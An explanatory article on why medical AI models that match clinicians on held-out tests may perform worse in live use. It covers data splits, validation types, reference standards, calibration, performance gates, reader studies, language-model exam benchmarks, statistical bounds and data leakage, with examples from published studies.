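# Human-Level Performance Tests for Medical AI and Why Passing Them Does Not Guarantee Performance on Live Data

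## How a medical model is trained, tested and scored

In a human-level performance test, developers compare the errors of a medical AI model with those of clinicians on the same task. The task may be reading X-rays, retinal photographs or pathology slides, or estimating from a patient's record the chance of an event such as sepsis or death. If the model makes no more errors than the clinicians, the developers often treat it as ready for a hospital trial, a regulator's review or sale. The test uses cases collected and labelled beforehand. In use, the model works on data from the hospital's own patients, scanners and records, and some models that passed the test then perform worse.

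*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) cites more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, more than 300 for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the prognosis of covid-19. Very few reach routine practice, which Collins and colleagues attribute partly to poor or missing evaluation. The value of a test score depends on the cases used, the answers counted as correct and the measure chosen.

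### From labelled images to live data

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness if nobody catches it in time. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), a team largely from Google, built a model to detect it in photographs of the back of the eye. The model was a deep neural network, a program with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. The team started with 128,175 photographs. A panel of 54 US ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded each one three to seven times, and those grades became the labels.

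Training repeats the same steps many times. The network grades a photograph, and the training software compares that grade with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. The images used for this are the training set. Developers keep back other images, the development set, to compare versions of the model, decide when to stop training and choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. They may check the model against these images as often as they like. Gulshan and colleagues used their development data to set two thresholds, one that kept false alarms low and one that kept missed cases low.

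Developers should not see the test set until the model is final. In early 2016, Gulshan and colleagues ran their finished model on two separate collections of photographs, one with 9,963 from 4,997 patients. At least seven board-certified ophthalmologists graded both collections. The model did well, but the team wrote that further research was needed to determine whether using it in a clinic was feasible and whether it improved care.

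Live data are the inputs a model receives in routine care, after testing. Nobody has cleaned or selected them for the model, and they have no labels, so anyone scoring a model in use must obtain the right answers separately. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) did this for a Google retinal system by sampling 4,537 patients at random from more than 600,000. The system detected 97.0% of those with severe or worse retinopathy and correctly cleared 96.4% of the rest. These results are not directly comparable with those of the 2016 model, which had a broader target of moderate or worse disease.

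The names of these data sets cause confusion. The US medical device regulator, the FDA (Food and Drug Administration), uses "tuning data" for what machine-learning engineers often call the validation set, because "validation" already has a legal meaning in its regulations. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, however, defines "validation data" as the data used for tuning. Clinical statisticians use "validation" for the scoring of a finished model. If a team says it "validated" a model on 5,000 scans, it may have tuned the model on those scans or kept them unused until the final test.

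Developers' access to test data is restricted to keep test scores reliable. When developers change a model in response to its test score, the test set becomes a second development set and its score overstates the model's performance. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a non-binding draft guidance, therefore asks manufacturers to show how they kept test data away from the development team. It also says test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Under the guidance, manufacturers may clean their training data, but should process test data only in ways that would be possible with real inputs. MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the FDA still planned to issue a final version.

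A careless split can also spoil a test, even if no one looks at the test data beforehand. If one photograph of a patient is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model can score higher by recognising the patient. *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence*, a 2021 guide to evaluating fertility models, recommends keeping all embryos from one couple in the same set because their images and outcomes are correlated.

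### Overfitting

A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of the development data that do not hold in new data. A network with millions of weights can more or less memorise its training examples. The usual symptom, according to the embryo guide, is that performance on the development set rises early in training and may later start to fall. Developers watch for this decline and stop training when it begins.

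Simple models overfit too. Collins and colleagues used the records of 20,207 trauma patients, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days, to build models that predicted those deaths from four clinical variables (age, sex, blood pressure and a coma score) and ten variables of random noise. They fitted the models to 500 resampled subsets of 200 to 10,000 patients and scored each model on the same patients it was fitted to. They used the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A model fitted to all the patients scores 0.815. In the small samples, scores ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and were much too high on average. This inflation almost disappeared in very large samples.

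In most cases, Collins and colleagues advise against testing a model on patients held back at random. If the dataset is small, the split leaves too few patients to build the model and too few to test it. If it is very large, overfitting is slight and the held-back patients add little information. They prefer resampling methods such as cross-validation, in which the team rebuilds the model several times, tests it each time on a different portion of patients left out of training, and averages the scores. Their objection is sound when a random split is used to estimate performance, but it applies less to a test set that an outside party keeps hidden from developers, because hiding it also stops them from trying version after version until one scores well.

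### Internal, temporal and external validation

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, divides the usual practice into three forms. Internal validation tests the model on held-out data from the source that supplied the training data. Temporal validation uses patients from a later period in the same health system. External validation uses data from an institution or population that played no part in development. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, also count validation on a later time period as external. They say that internal validation checks for overfitting and reproducibility, while external validation checks whether the model works in other settings.

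*A clinically applicable and generalizable deep learning model for anterior mediastinal tumors* describes a recent model for tumours in the front of the chest that had an unusually clear external test. The team had 711 CT scans, one per patient, from 136 institutions. It trained the model on 485 scans from 13 institutions, tuned it on 62 from four, and tested it on 164 from 121 institutions that had contributed nothing to training or tuning. Most test sets cover far fewer hospitals. But all 164 test scans had slices 5 mm thick, so the test gives little evidence of how the model would perform at hospitals that use thinner slices.

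Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) write in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, that internal validation almost always overstates real-world performance. They call external validation the minimum for credibility, and warn that success at one outside site does not guarantee success at the next. Collins and colleagues object to the phrase "validated model" altogether, because readers may take it as a sign of approval when it means only that someone tested the model. They expect performance to vary between places and periods, and see no way to prove a model valid everywhere.

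### The answer that counts as correct

Every score also depends on a reference standard, the answer treated as correct. It may be a biopsy result, a later event such as death, or the reading of an expert panel. For the 2016 retinal model, it was the majority decision of the ophthalmologists. A score against a panel measures agreement with the panel, so if the panel misreads a photograph and the model reads it correctly, the model's answer is counted as wrong.

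The choice of standard can change the model's task. Abdelqader and colleagues give the example of sepsis, which a team might define by billing codes, by a surveillance definition, by what doctors wrote or by the treatment patients received. Each definition produces a different model. When a panel of clinicians sets the standard, the FDA's draft guidance asks manufacturers to report how many clinicians took part, what information they could see, how they settled disagreements and how much their judgments varied.

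### What the alarms mean

Three measures describe the performance of a model that either flags a patient or does not. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, which is what a doctor wants to know when the model flags someone.

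Sensitivity is measured only on patients who have the disease, and specificity only on patients who don't. Positive predictive value is calculated from both groups, so it depends on how common the disease is. A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a positive predictive value of about 69% in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, but only about 8% in a screening programme where 1% do.

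| | Clinic, 20% have the disease | Screening, 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 2,000 | 100 |
| True alarms | 1,800 | 90 |
| Missed cases | 200 | 10 |
| Patients without the disease | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | 800 | 990 |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 8% |

About two in three of the model's alarms are correct in the clinic, compared with one in twelve in the screening programme, although the model is the same. Accuracy does not reflect this difference, because the model gives the right answer for 9,000 of the 10,000 patients in each setting. A rule that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate in the screening programme.

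Sensitivity and specificity may change when a model is used in a new setting, although the table treats them as fixed. Patients in a specialist clinic, for example, often have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. In *TRIAGE*, Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026) list this "spectrum effect", along with prevalence, among the things a reader needs to know before interpreting a score.

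### Good ranking, wrong risks

Many models produce a number between 0 and 1 and raise an alarm when it reaches a threshold set by the hospital. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so clinicians can use it to judge how well the model sorts patients by priority. Like sensitivity and specificity, the AUROC does not fall just because a disease is rare, and Fazilati and colleagues caution that it can look optimistic when cases are scarce.

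The AUROC does not measure calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted risks match observed frequencies. In the FDA's example, if a well-calibrated model gives patients a 20% probability of breast cancer, about 20 in 100 of them should have it.

A model can rank patients perfectly and still misstate their risks. Suppose a model scores ten patients, two of whom have the disease. It gives the two sick patients risks of 90% and 80%, and the eight healthy patients risks of 70%, 60%, 60%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% and 40%. Both sick patients have higher risks than every healthy patient, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. But the ten risks add up to six expected cases, and only two patients have the disease. A hospital that treated everyone at 50% or above would treat nine of the ten. Dividing every risk by three would reduce the expected number of cases to two and leave the ranking and the AUROC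 unchanged.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example from two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk. In an external validation on two million patients, NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC than QRISK2-2011 (0.776 versus 0.771), but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and QRISK2-2011 would select 110. Anyone choosing on AUROC alone would have picked the model that selects nearly twice as many men.

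Two numbers summarise calibration. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* gives the standard equation, which works on log-odds (the logarithm of the risk divided by one minus the risk):

log-odds of observed risk = α + β × log-odds of predicted risk

The intercept, α, should be 0. A negative value means that the model tends to overestimate risk, and a positive value means that it tends to underestimate it. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1.04, a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to a real risk of about 26%. The slope, β, should be 1. If it is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, so the model overestimates high risks and underestimates low ones. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.63, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to a real risk of about 80%, and a predicted 10% to about 20%.

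Both of those values come from a real case in Van Calster and colleagues. A model for blocked coronary arteries was built on data from 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres, then tested on 4,888 other patients in Innsbruck, where it had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. It overestimated risk even though the disease was more common in Innsbruck (44% of patients) than in the development data (31%), so the difference in prevalence alone would have been a poor guide to the direction of the error. An internal test could have revealed part of the problem, since a slope below 1 is a typical sign of overfitting, but not the wrong average, because the average predicted risk matches the event rate anyway in data from the original source.

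### Performance gates

A performance gate is a level of measured performance, set in advance, that a model must reach before it moves to the next stage of development or use. In a human-level gate, that level is the error rate of clinicians, but a gate can be set at any level. For example, the FDA's benchmark in the pivotal trials of IDx, an automated retinal screening system, was 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity.

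*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a 2025 study from India, applied that benchmark to one of several retinal algorithms it had tested. The algorithm had the highest specificity (96.0%) and accuracy (88.4%) of the group, but its sensitivity was only 68.3%, well below the benchmark. It missed nearly a third of the patients it was meant to detect, yet it would have passed a test that required only a minimum accuracy of, for example, 85%.

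A pass, then, holds for a particular set of cases, a reference standard, a measure and a threshold. Several kinds of evidence bear on whether it also holds in routine care. From the most distant to the closest, they are:

1. comparisons of models with clinicians on stored cases;
2. experiments that deliberately change the data or the setting;
3. external validation on stored data from other hospitals;
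4. silent runs, in which a hospital runs the model on live data but hides the output from those who treat the patients;
5. randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients or clinicians get the model's help;
6. observation of models in everyday use, including hospitals' own monitoring and regulators' records of faults and recalls.

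## The human-level bar and what meeting it shows

Engineers compare models with people partly because it helps them build better models. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018), a guide for engineering teams, gives three reasons. People who do a task well can label the training examples accurately. They can also look at a model's mistakes and work out what information it failed to use. Finally, their error rate gives the team a realistic target. If a person errs on 2% of cases and the model on 10%, at least eight percentage points of the model's error are avoidable. The guide adds that progress usually slows once a model outperforms people, because they can no longer help much in these ways.

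Researchers also came to treat human-level performance as something to beat. In *AI Versus Human-Level Performance* (2020), Ng describes outperforming humans as a goal of academic work from speech recognition to X-ray diagnosis, because a team that does it can point to a milestone and publish a paper. Stanford HAI's *AI rivals radiologist-level X-ray screening for certain lung diseases* (2018), a typical announcement, describes an algorithm that checked chest X-rays for several diseases in seconds.

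### Which human?

In a radiology example Ng uses in his teaching, an untrained person misclassifies 3% of a set of images, a typical doctor 1%, an experienced doctor 0.7%, and a team of experienced doctors who discuss each image 0.5%. Any of the four rates could be called human-level error, and the right choice depends on what the developer wants to know.

An engineer usually wants an estimate of Bayes error, the lowest error that any method could achieve from the same inputs. It can be above zero because some images don't contain the answer, such as an X-ray that doesn't show a tumour because it is too small. Nobody can measure Bayes error directly, but it can't be higher than any human error rate on the same inputs. The typical doctor's result shows that it is 1% or lower, and the team's result shows that it is 0.5% or lower, so the team's figure is the best estimate of the four. That figure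 may still be too high, because a larger or more experienced team might do better.

A developer arguing for deployment may prefer to use the typical doctor's 1% error rate as the bar. If a typical doctor would otherwise read the images, a model that makes fewer errors could be an improvement, and Ng accepts that this might justify using it in some settings. But the developer of a model with 0.8% error could truthfully call it better than a typical doctor even though it would make 60% more errors than the team of doctors.

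### Splitting the error into parts

With an estimate of Bayes error, engineers can divide a model's error into three gaps:

- avoidable bias = training error − estimated Bayes error
- variance = error on unseen examples from the training source − training error
- data mismatch = error on examples from the intended setting − error on unseen examples from the training source

The estimated Bayes error plus the three gaps equals the error in the intended setting. Ng offers these as working definitions to help a team decide what to fix, and notes that statisticians define bias and variance differently.

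Suppose a model has a training error of 1% and a development error of 5%, and both sets of images come from the same hospital. The model matches a typical doctor on the training images, so its avoidable bias is zero by that standard, or 0.5 points by the team's. Its variance is four points, so it is overfitted. On unseen images it makes five times as many errors as a typical doctor. More training data would probably help, and so might regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting fine details of its examples.

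A second model also has a training error of 1%. It gets 1.5% wrong on unseen images from the same hospital and 10% wrong on images from the hospital that plans to use it. Relative to the team's error rate, its avoidable bias is 0.5 points, its variance 0.5 and its data mismatch 8.5. It already performs well on the first hospital's images, so training it on more of them would help little. Ng advises finding out how the two sets of images differ and looking for training data that resemble the second set, though he warns that this may not work.

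Without the middle measurement, the developers would know only the 1% and the 10%, and could not tell whether the model failed because the images were new to it or because they came from a different source. Ng therefore recommends holding back part of the training data as what he calls a "training dev set".

Now suppose a performance gate requires an error of 2% or less, which allows the model twice the typical doctor's error. The result depends on where the developers measure the error:

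| Images used for the gate | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1%, passes | 1%, passes |
| Unseen images from the same hospital | 5%, fails | 1.5%, passes |
| Images from the intended hospital | Not measured | 10%, fails |

Testing a model for human-level performance on its training images detects neither overfitting nor a mismatch between those images and the intended hospital's. Few developers would do this deliberately, but splitting the data carelessly has a similar effect. Testing on unseen images from the same source, called internal validation, detects overfitting but not the mismatch, which shows up only on images from the intended hospital.

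The model's 10% error rate at the second hospital should also be compared with doctors' error rate there, because that hospital's images might be harder to read. Ng suggests asking people to label examples from the new setting and measuring their errors. The model would be close to human level there if typical doctors got 9% of the images wrong, but it would make ten times as many errors as they do if they still got 1% wrong.

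The choice of human error rate matters most when a model is already good. For a model with 5% training error and 6% development error, avoidable bias is between 4 and 4.5 points whichever doctors' error rate is used, clearly more than the one-point variance. For a model with errors of 0.7% and 0.8%, the team's error rate gives an avoidable bias of 0.2 points, twice the variance, so the developers should try to fit the training data better. The experienced doctor's rate gives a bias of zero, which might lead them to conclude wrongly that the model has nothing more to learn from the training set. Differences this small are also hard to measure, since 0.2 points is two images in a set of 1,000.

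### How reader studies produce the human figure

Researchers measure human error rates through reader studies, scoring clinicians and a model on the same stored cases against one reference standard. Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022) ran one in the form of an exam, reported in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*. They were responding to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years.

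UK radiologists must pass the fellowship examination before they can practise independently as consultants. One part gives candidates 35 minutes to interpret 30 radiographs, and they must get at least 27 right. The Royal College declined to release old papers, so the researchers used ten mock exams that the lead author had written for trainees, containing 300 radiographs in all. They recruited 26 radiologists who had passed the real exam within the previous year.

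About half the radiographs were abnormal. Reader studies often include far more disease than a clinic would see, because researchers need enough abnormal cases to measure sensitivity. If 1% of patients had the disease, 300 consecutive images would contain about three cases. But a reader who expects every second image to be abnormal may read each image differently from one who expects one in a hundred. Each abnormal radiograph in the mock exams had only one problem, and the researchers chose cases at least as hard as those in the real exam.

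The radiologists received no clinical information. In a hospital, they would usually know why a doctor had ordered the image and could often look at earlier ones. Withholding this information gives the radiologists and the model the same inputs, which makes the test of image reading fair. But it may also make the radiologists perform worse than they do at work, so a model that matches them in such a study might not match them in the hospital.

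Two consultant radiologists had checked the answers, using follow-up images where available. When people set the reference standard by looking at the same images as the readers, part of the measured human error is disagreement between people. In *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2* (2020), Ng gives the example of two people inspecting phones for scratches. If the first person's answers count as correct and the second disagrees on one phone in ten, human-level accuracy is 90%.

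When the human-level bar is how often two people agree, a model can score above it without being any better at the task. In *Data-Centric AI Development*, Ng imagines transcribers who write the same hesitation as "um" 70% of the time and use another spelling otherwise. Two transcribers will agree on 58% of the clips (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that always writes "um" will match the label 70% of the time, 12 points above the human figure. The same could happen with a faint shadow that 70% of radiologists would call a nodule. Ng recommends agreeing on a clearer labelling rule, which raises the human figure and usually improves the model as well. A biopsy result avoids this particular problem because it doesn't depend on how someone read the image.

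### The results of the mock examination

The AI candidate was Smarturgences, a commercial product from the French company Milvue. More than ten European institutions were using it in patient care. It was trained on over 600,000 chest, bone and joint radiographs to detect seven kinds of abnormality. Milvue had not certified it for images of the skull, spine or abdomen, and it gave no result for 41 of the 300 radiographs.

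When Shelmerdine and colleagues left those 41 out, the AI passed two of the ten exams. When they counted the 41 as wrong, as an examiner would if a human left them blank, the AI passed none. The average radiologist passed four.

On the radiographs it could interpret, the AI was right 79.5% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the average radiologist. It found nearly the same share of the abnormalities (83.6% versus 84.1%) but raised false alarms on about a quarter of the normal images, roughly twice the radiologists' rate. The product marks some findings as doubtful. When the researchers ignored those, it raised far fewer false alarms but detected only about two-thirds of the abnormalities, so its accuracy barely changed.

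Whether 79.5% counts as human level depends on which radiologist the AI is compared with. The radiologists scored between 76.1% and 91.9% on the same images. The best passed nine exams and three passed only one, although all 26 had recently qualified. The AI did better than the weakest radiologists in the study but ranked 26th of 27 candidates overall.

The AI also made different errors from the radiologists. It misread 14 of the 148 radiographs that more than 90% of the radiologists interpreted correctly. In one case it reported a fracture in a child's shoulder that all 26 radiologists had recognised as normal. But it correctly read half of the 20 radiographs that most radiologists got wrong, often images of hands and feet, which have many small bones to check.

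The radiologists took the mock exams unsupervised and said the exams were harder than the real one. The product's makers had never intended it to work alone or take an exam. The study is better evidence of how a model and a group of radiologists compare on difficult images than of whether the product is useful in a hospital. Researchers have also published reviews that pool many comparisons of AI with clinicians, which give a broader view than a study of one product.

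### Thresholds fixed before a trial

A developer can also set the bar as two numerical thresholds and test the model on new patients. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) did this in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* for IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy that is more than mild. IDx-DR became the first AI system that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician checking the images.

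The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care sites in 2017. Staff with no experience photographing eyes took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs and retinal scans of the same patients, and experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them to set the reference standard. IDx, the maker, paid for the trial, but an outside firm held the locked software so the company could not change it or see the results early.

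The protocol had two pairs of thresholds. The 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity mentioned earlier were endpoints the team had discussed with the FDA. The formal statistical test used lower thresholds, and the trial would succeed only if the data ruled out a true sensitivity below 75% and a true specificity below 77.5%.

| | Floor for the statistical test | Endpoint | Result (95% confidence interval) |
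|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

The system passed on both measures. The confidence interval for sensitivity, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, lies entirely above 75% but extends below 85%. So the trial gives strong evidence that the system finds more than 75% of cases, and weaker evidence that it finds more than 85%.

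These figures cover the 819 participants who had both a usable AI result and a reference grade. The system gave no result for another 33 whose photographs it rated inadequate. Ten of those 33 had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would lower the observed sensitivity from 87.4% to about 83%, although a clinic might well send such patients to a specialist anyway.

An almost identical version of the system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, so it missed about 3% of cases there and about 13% in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues expected a drop and suggest three causes. The newly trained staff took poorer photographs than experts would have, the patients were less selected than those in a laboratory set, and the reading centre could see signs of disease that were not visible in the images the AI received. The third cause made the reference standard stricter, so not all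 of the drop reflects worse performance by the model.

The trial did not test ophthalmologists alongside the system. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, as judged by the same grading scale. The trial's 85% endpoint was higher than all three results, though the comparison is rough because the patients were different.

Later developers have faced higher thresholds. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), written largely by staff of the company that makes the system, reports preset goals of 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity. In the first of three studies, the system reached 93.0% sensitivity and 91.4% specificity, and both confidence intervals were entirely above the goals. But only 12.3% of the participants had the disease, and about two in five positive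 results were false.

Fixing thresholds in advance prevents a developer from choosing a bar that the model has already cleared, but it doesn't settle how high the bar should be. Both systems passed their pivotal trials, one with a sensitivity floor of 75% and the other with a sensitivity goal of 82%.

### Exam scores of language models

A common bar for large language models is the medical licensing exam. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested three general-purpose models from late 2025 and two products made for clinicians. They used 500 questions from MedQA, in the style of the US licensing exam, and 500 requests from HealthBench, which scores free-text answers against criteria agreed by doctors.

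| System | Exam questions correct | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence (clinical product) | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI (clinical product) | 88.4% | 75.2% |

The exam questions separated the systems less well than HealthBench did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenEvidence were statistically indistinguishable on the exam but 13 points apart on HealthBench. The two clinical products lost marks on HealthBench mainly for incomplete answers, poor communication and inattention to context. But HealthBench has its own weakness, because another language model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers.

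OpenEvidence's maker had announced a perfect score on licensing-exam questions, about ten points above the result in this test. Vishwanath and colleagues also warn that models may have been trained on the benchmark questions, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization. Other researchers have altered familiar questions to test how much models depend on them.

No doctors answered the 500 questions, so the study compares the models with each other and with an exam standard. Passing a licensing exam is only part of qualifying as a doctor, which also takes years of examining patients under supervision. An exam question supplies the relevant facts in a short paragraph, but a doctor often has to find them by asking the patient, ordering tests and reading an untidy record. Vishwanath and colleagues call for clinical trials that measure what happens to patients.

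### What the comparison can and cannot support

A model's score is easier to interpret when people have read the same cases, because the comparison partly accounts for how hard those cases are. An accuracy of 79.5%, for example, looks less poor beside the 84.8% that recently qualified radiologists averaged on the same images.

Comparing a model with humans is also relevant to a hospital's decision, which is usually between the model and whatever patients would get without it. That alternative may fall short of specialist care. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as recommended, so for many of them the alternative to an AI screening test is no test. Shelmerdine and colleagues suggest that a model somewhat below radiologist level could still help doctors in places where no radiologist can read an image straight away. In such cases,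 requiring specialist-level performance could exclude a useful model.

Ng led research that reported radiologist-level results but later became more cautious about them. In *AI Versus Human-Level Performance*, he asks whether a hospital should adopt an X-ray system because it outperforms radiologists on a test set, and answers "Hardly." Administrators also care about safety, bias and performance on rare conditions. Another of his letters, *High Test-Set Accuracy Is Not Enough*, describes an engineer who keeps telling a product manager "It did well on the test set!" when the manager's application doesn't work.

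A model could miss all 50 cases of a rare cancer among 10,000 images and still match the typical doctor's 1% error rate, because those misses would add only 0.5 percentage points to its own. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medicine and imaging, told Knowable Magazine that even a model that is on average more reliable than a skilled radiologist will make some mistakes that humans would not. The radiologist then has to find a few unfamiliar errors among many correct answers.

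Ng worries mainly about moving a model between hospitals. In *Why AI Projects Fail, Part 3*, he says his group and others have matched or beaten radiologists with models trained and tested on data from one leading hospital with good machines and well-trained technicians. At an older hospital whose machines produce different-looking images, such a model would probably miss conditions it used to detect and report others that aren't there. He told a Stanford panel, covered in Radiology Business' *Artificial intelligence may not upend radiology until 2030s*, that a human radiologist "can walk down the street to the other hospital and do just ..."

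This is a good reason to trust a radiologist's score to hold at other hospitals more than an equal score from a model. Radiologists have usually trained on images from many machines, and they can notice that an image looks odd and ask for another. This experience and judgment are part of why people trust their scores to hold elsewhere, but a reader study at one hospital doesn't measure them. However, Ng gives no measurements for his claim about radiologists, who may also do somewhat worse on unfamiliar images. To check, researchers could have the first hospital's radiologists and the model read the same images from the second hospital. If the radiologists' error stayed near 1% while the model's rose to 10%, the equal scores at the first hospital would have been a good predictor only of the radiologists' performance at the second.

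## Why a good test score may not carry over

Developers use a test score to estimate how often a model will err on patients it has not yet seen. Statistical theory puts a limit on how wrong that estimate can be, but only under conditions that medical data often fail to meet. Even an estimate that is exactly right for one hospital may be inaccurate for another.

### What a held-out test guarantees

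Suppose a model misreads 100 of 1,000 test images, so its measured error is 10%. Its true error is the share it would misread among all the images the same source could ever supply. The two differ because the 1,000 images may happen to be easier or harder than usual. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the difference. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) uses it to derive a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

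true error ≤ measured error + √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of test cases and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. The margin applies in both directions. For 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(40) is 3.69. Dividing 3.69 by 2,000 and taking the square root gives 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points, so the model's true error is probably between 5.7% and 14.3%.

The bound doesn't depend on the model's size or how developers trained it, which is why held-out tests are so useful. But halving the bound takes four times as many cases, and reducing it to one percentage point takes about 18,400. The bound is also conservative because it has to hold for any true error rate. For a measured error near 10%, an ordinary 95% confidence interval would be about 1.9 points either way.

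Sensitivity is harder to estimate precisely than overall error, because only patients with the disease count towards it. If 100 of the 1,000 patients have the disease, the bound on the gap between measured and true sensitivity is 13.6 points.

The bound also widens when developers test many models and keep the best. The model with the highest score is probably good, but its score is also more likely than the others to have been raised by luck. To be 95% sure that the bound holds for all of 100 models, the developers can allow only a 0.05% risk that it fails for each one. In the formula, 2/δ becomes 2k/δ, where k is the number of models, and the bound rises from 4.3 to 6.4 points.

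Something similar happens across a research field when many teams test models on small samples and the best results attract attention. *Machine learning for medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2022) compiled 478 studies of Alzheimer's diagnosis from brain images and found that those with more patients tended to report lower accuracy. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* reports overestimates in small test samples, even for dummy classifiers that ignored the patients' data.

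All of these figures depend on three conditions:

- The developers chose the model, or wrote the full list of candidates, before seeing any results on the test cases.
- The test cases are independent, so an error on one does not make an error on another more likely.
- The test cases come from the same source as the patients on whom a hospital will use the model.

### Several images from one patient

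Medical datasets often contain many images of each patient. If a model misreads one of them, it will probably misread others, because they show the same anatomy and often come from the same machine. A thousand images from 100 patients therefore contain less information than a thousand images from a thousand patients.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, for which *How many sites are enough?*, a paper on planning studies of Alzheimer's drugs, gives the usual formula:

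design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of cases per group, and the ICC (intraclass correlation) runs from 0, when cases in the same group are no more alike than cases from different groups, to 1, when they are identical. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With ten images per patient and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 1,000 images have an effective sample size of about 182. With an ICC of 1, the effective sample size is 100, the number of patients, and the Hoeffding bound is 13.6 points instead of 4.3.

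*PathoSafe* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows that treating cells from the same microscope slide as independent can make an error estimate too low. The study used about 3,600 blood cells from roughly 30 slides to calculate an upper limit on a malaria detector's error on degraded images. Treating every cell as independent gave a limit of 5.4%, but across 200 different selections of slides, that limit held in only 40. Treating each slide as one unit gave a limit of 25.2%, which held in all 200. The second limit is reliable but too high to be of much use in a clinic, and the other formulas tested could not lower it with so few slides.

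*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Dental Caries Detection*, a 2026 review, found that many studies treated several teeth or images from one person as independent, which makes their results look more precise than they are.

Ten thousand patients from one hospital can give a very precise estimate of a model's error at that hospital, but they count as only one observation of how the model performs at hospitals in general.

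### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model learns during training from information it would not have in real use, such as details of the test cases. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured the effect of one form, a split that puts images of the same person in both the training and test sets. They trained three neural networks to tell people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people using single slices of brain scans. In one version of the test they kept all of a person's slices in the same set, and in the other they shuffled all the slices before splitting them. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three networks.

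| Dataset | Split by person | Split by slice |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, OASIS, 200 people | 67% | 97% |
| Alzheimer's, OASIS, 34 people | 55% | 99% |
| Alzheimer's, ADNI, 200 people | 68% | 96% |
| Parkinson's, PPMI, 200 people | 48% | 95% |
| Parkinson's, Versilia, 34 people | 49% | 95% |
| OASIS, 200 people, random labels | 51% | 95% |

For the last row, Yagis and colleagues assigned each person a random diagnosis, so the scans contained no information about it. The networks still scored 95% when the slices were shuffled, which they could do only by recognising people they had seen in training and repeating the label. In a comparison with clinicians, this kind of leak would help the model but not a radiologist reading the same test slices.

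Leakage can be hard to spot in a published paper. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, a 2026 review of tools for diagnosing appendicitis in children, describes several ways it can happen. Researchers may use the whole dataset to choose the model's input measurements, and only then split it into training and test sets. Or they may balance the classes before the split by creating artificial patients that resemble real patients from the rarer class, and some of those real patients then end up in the test set.

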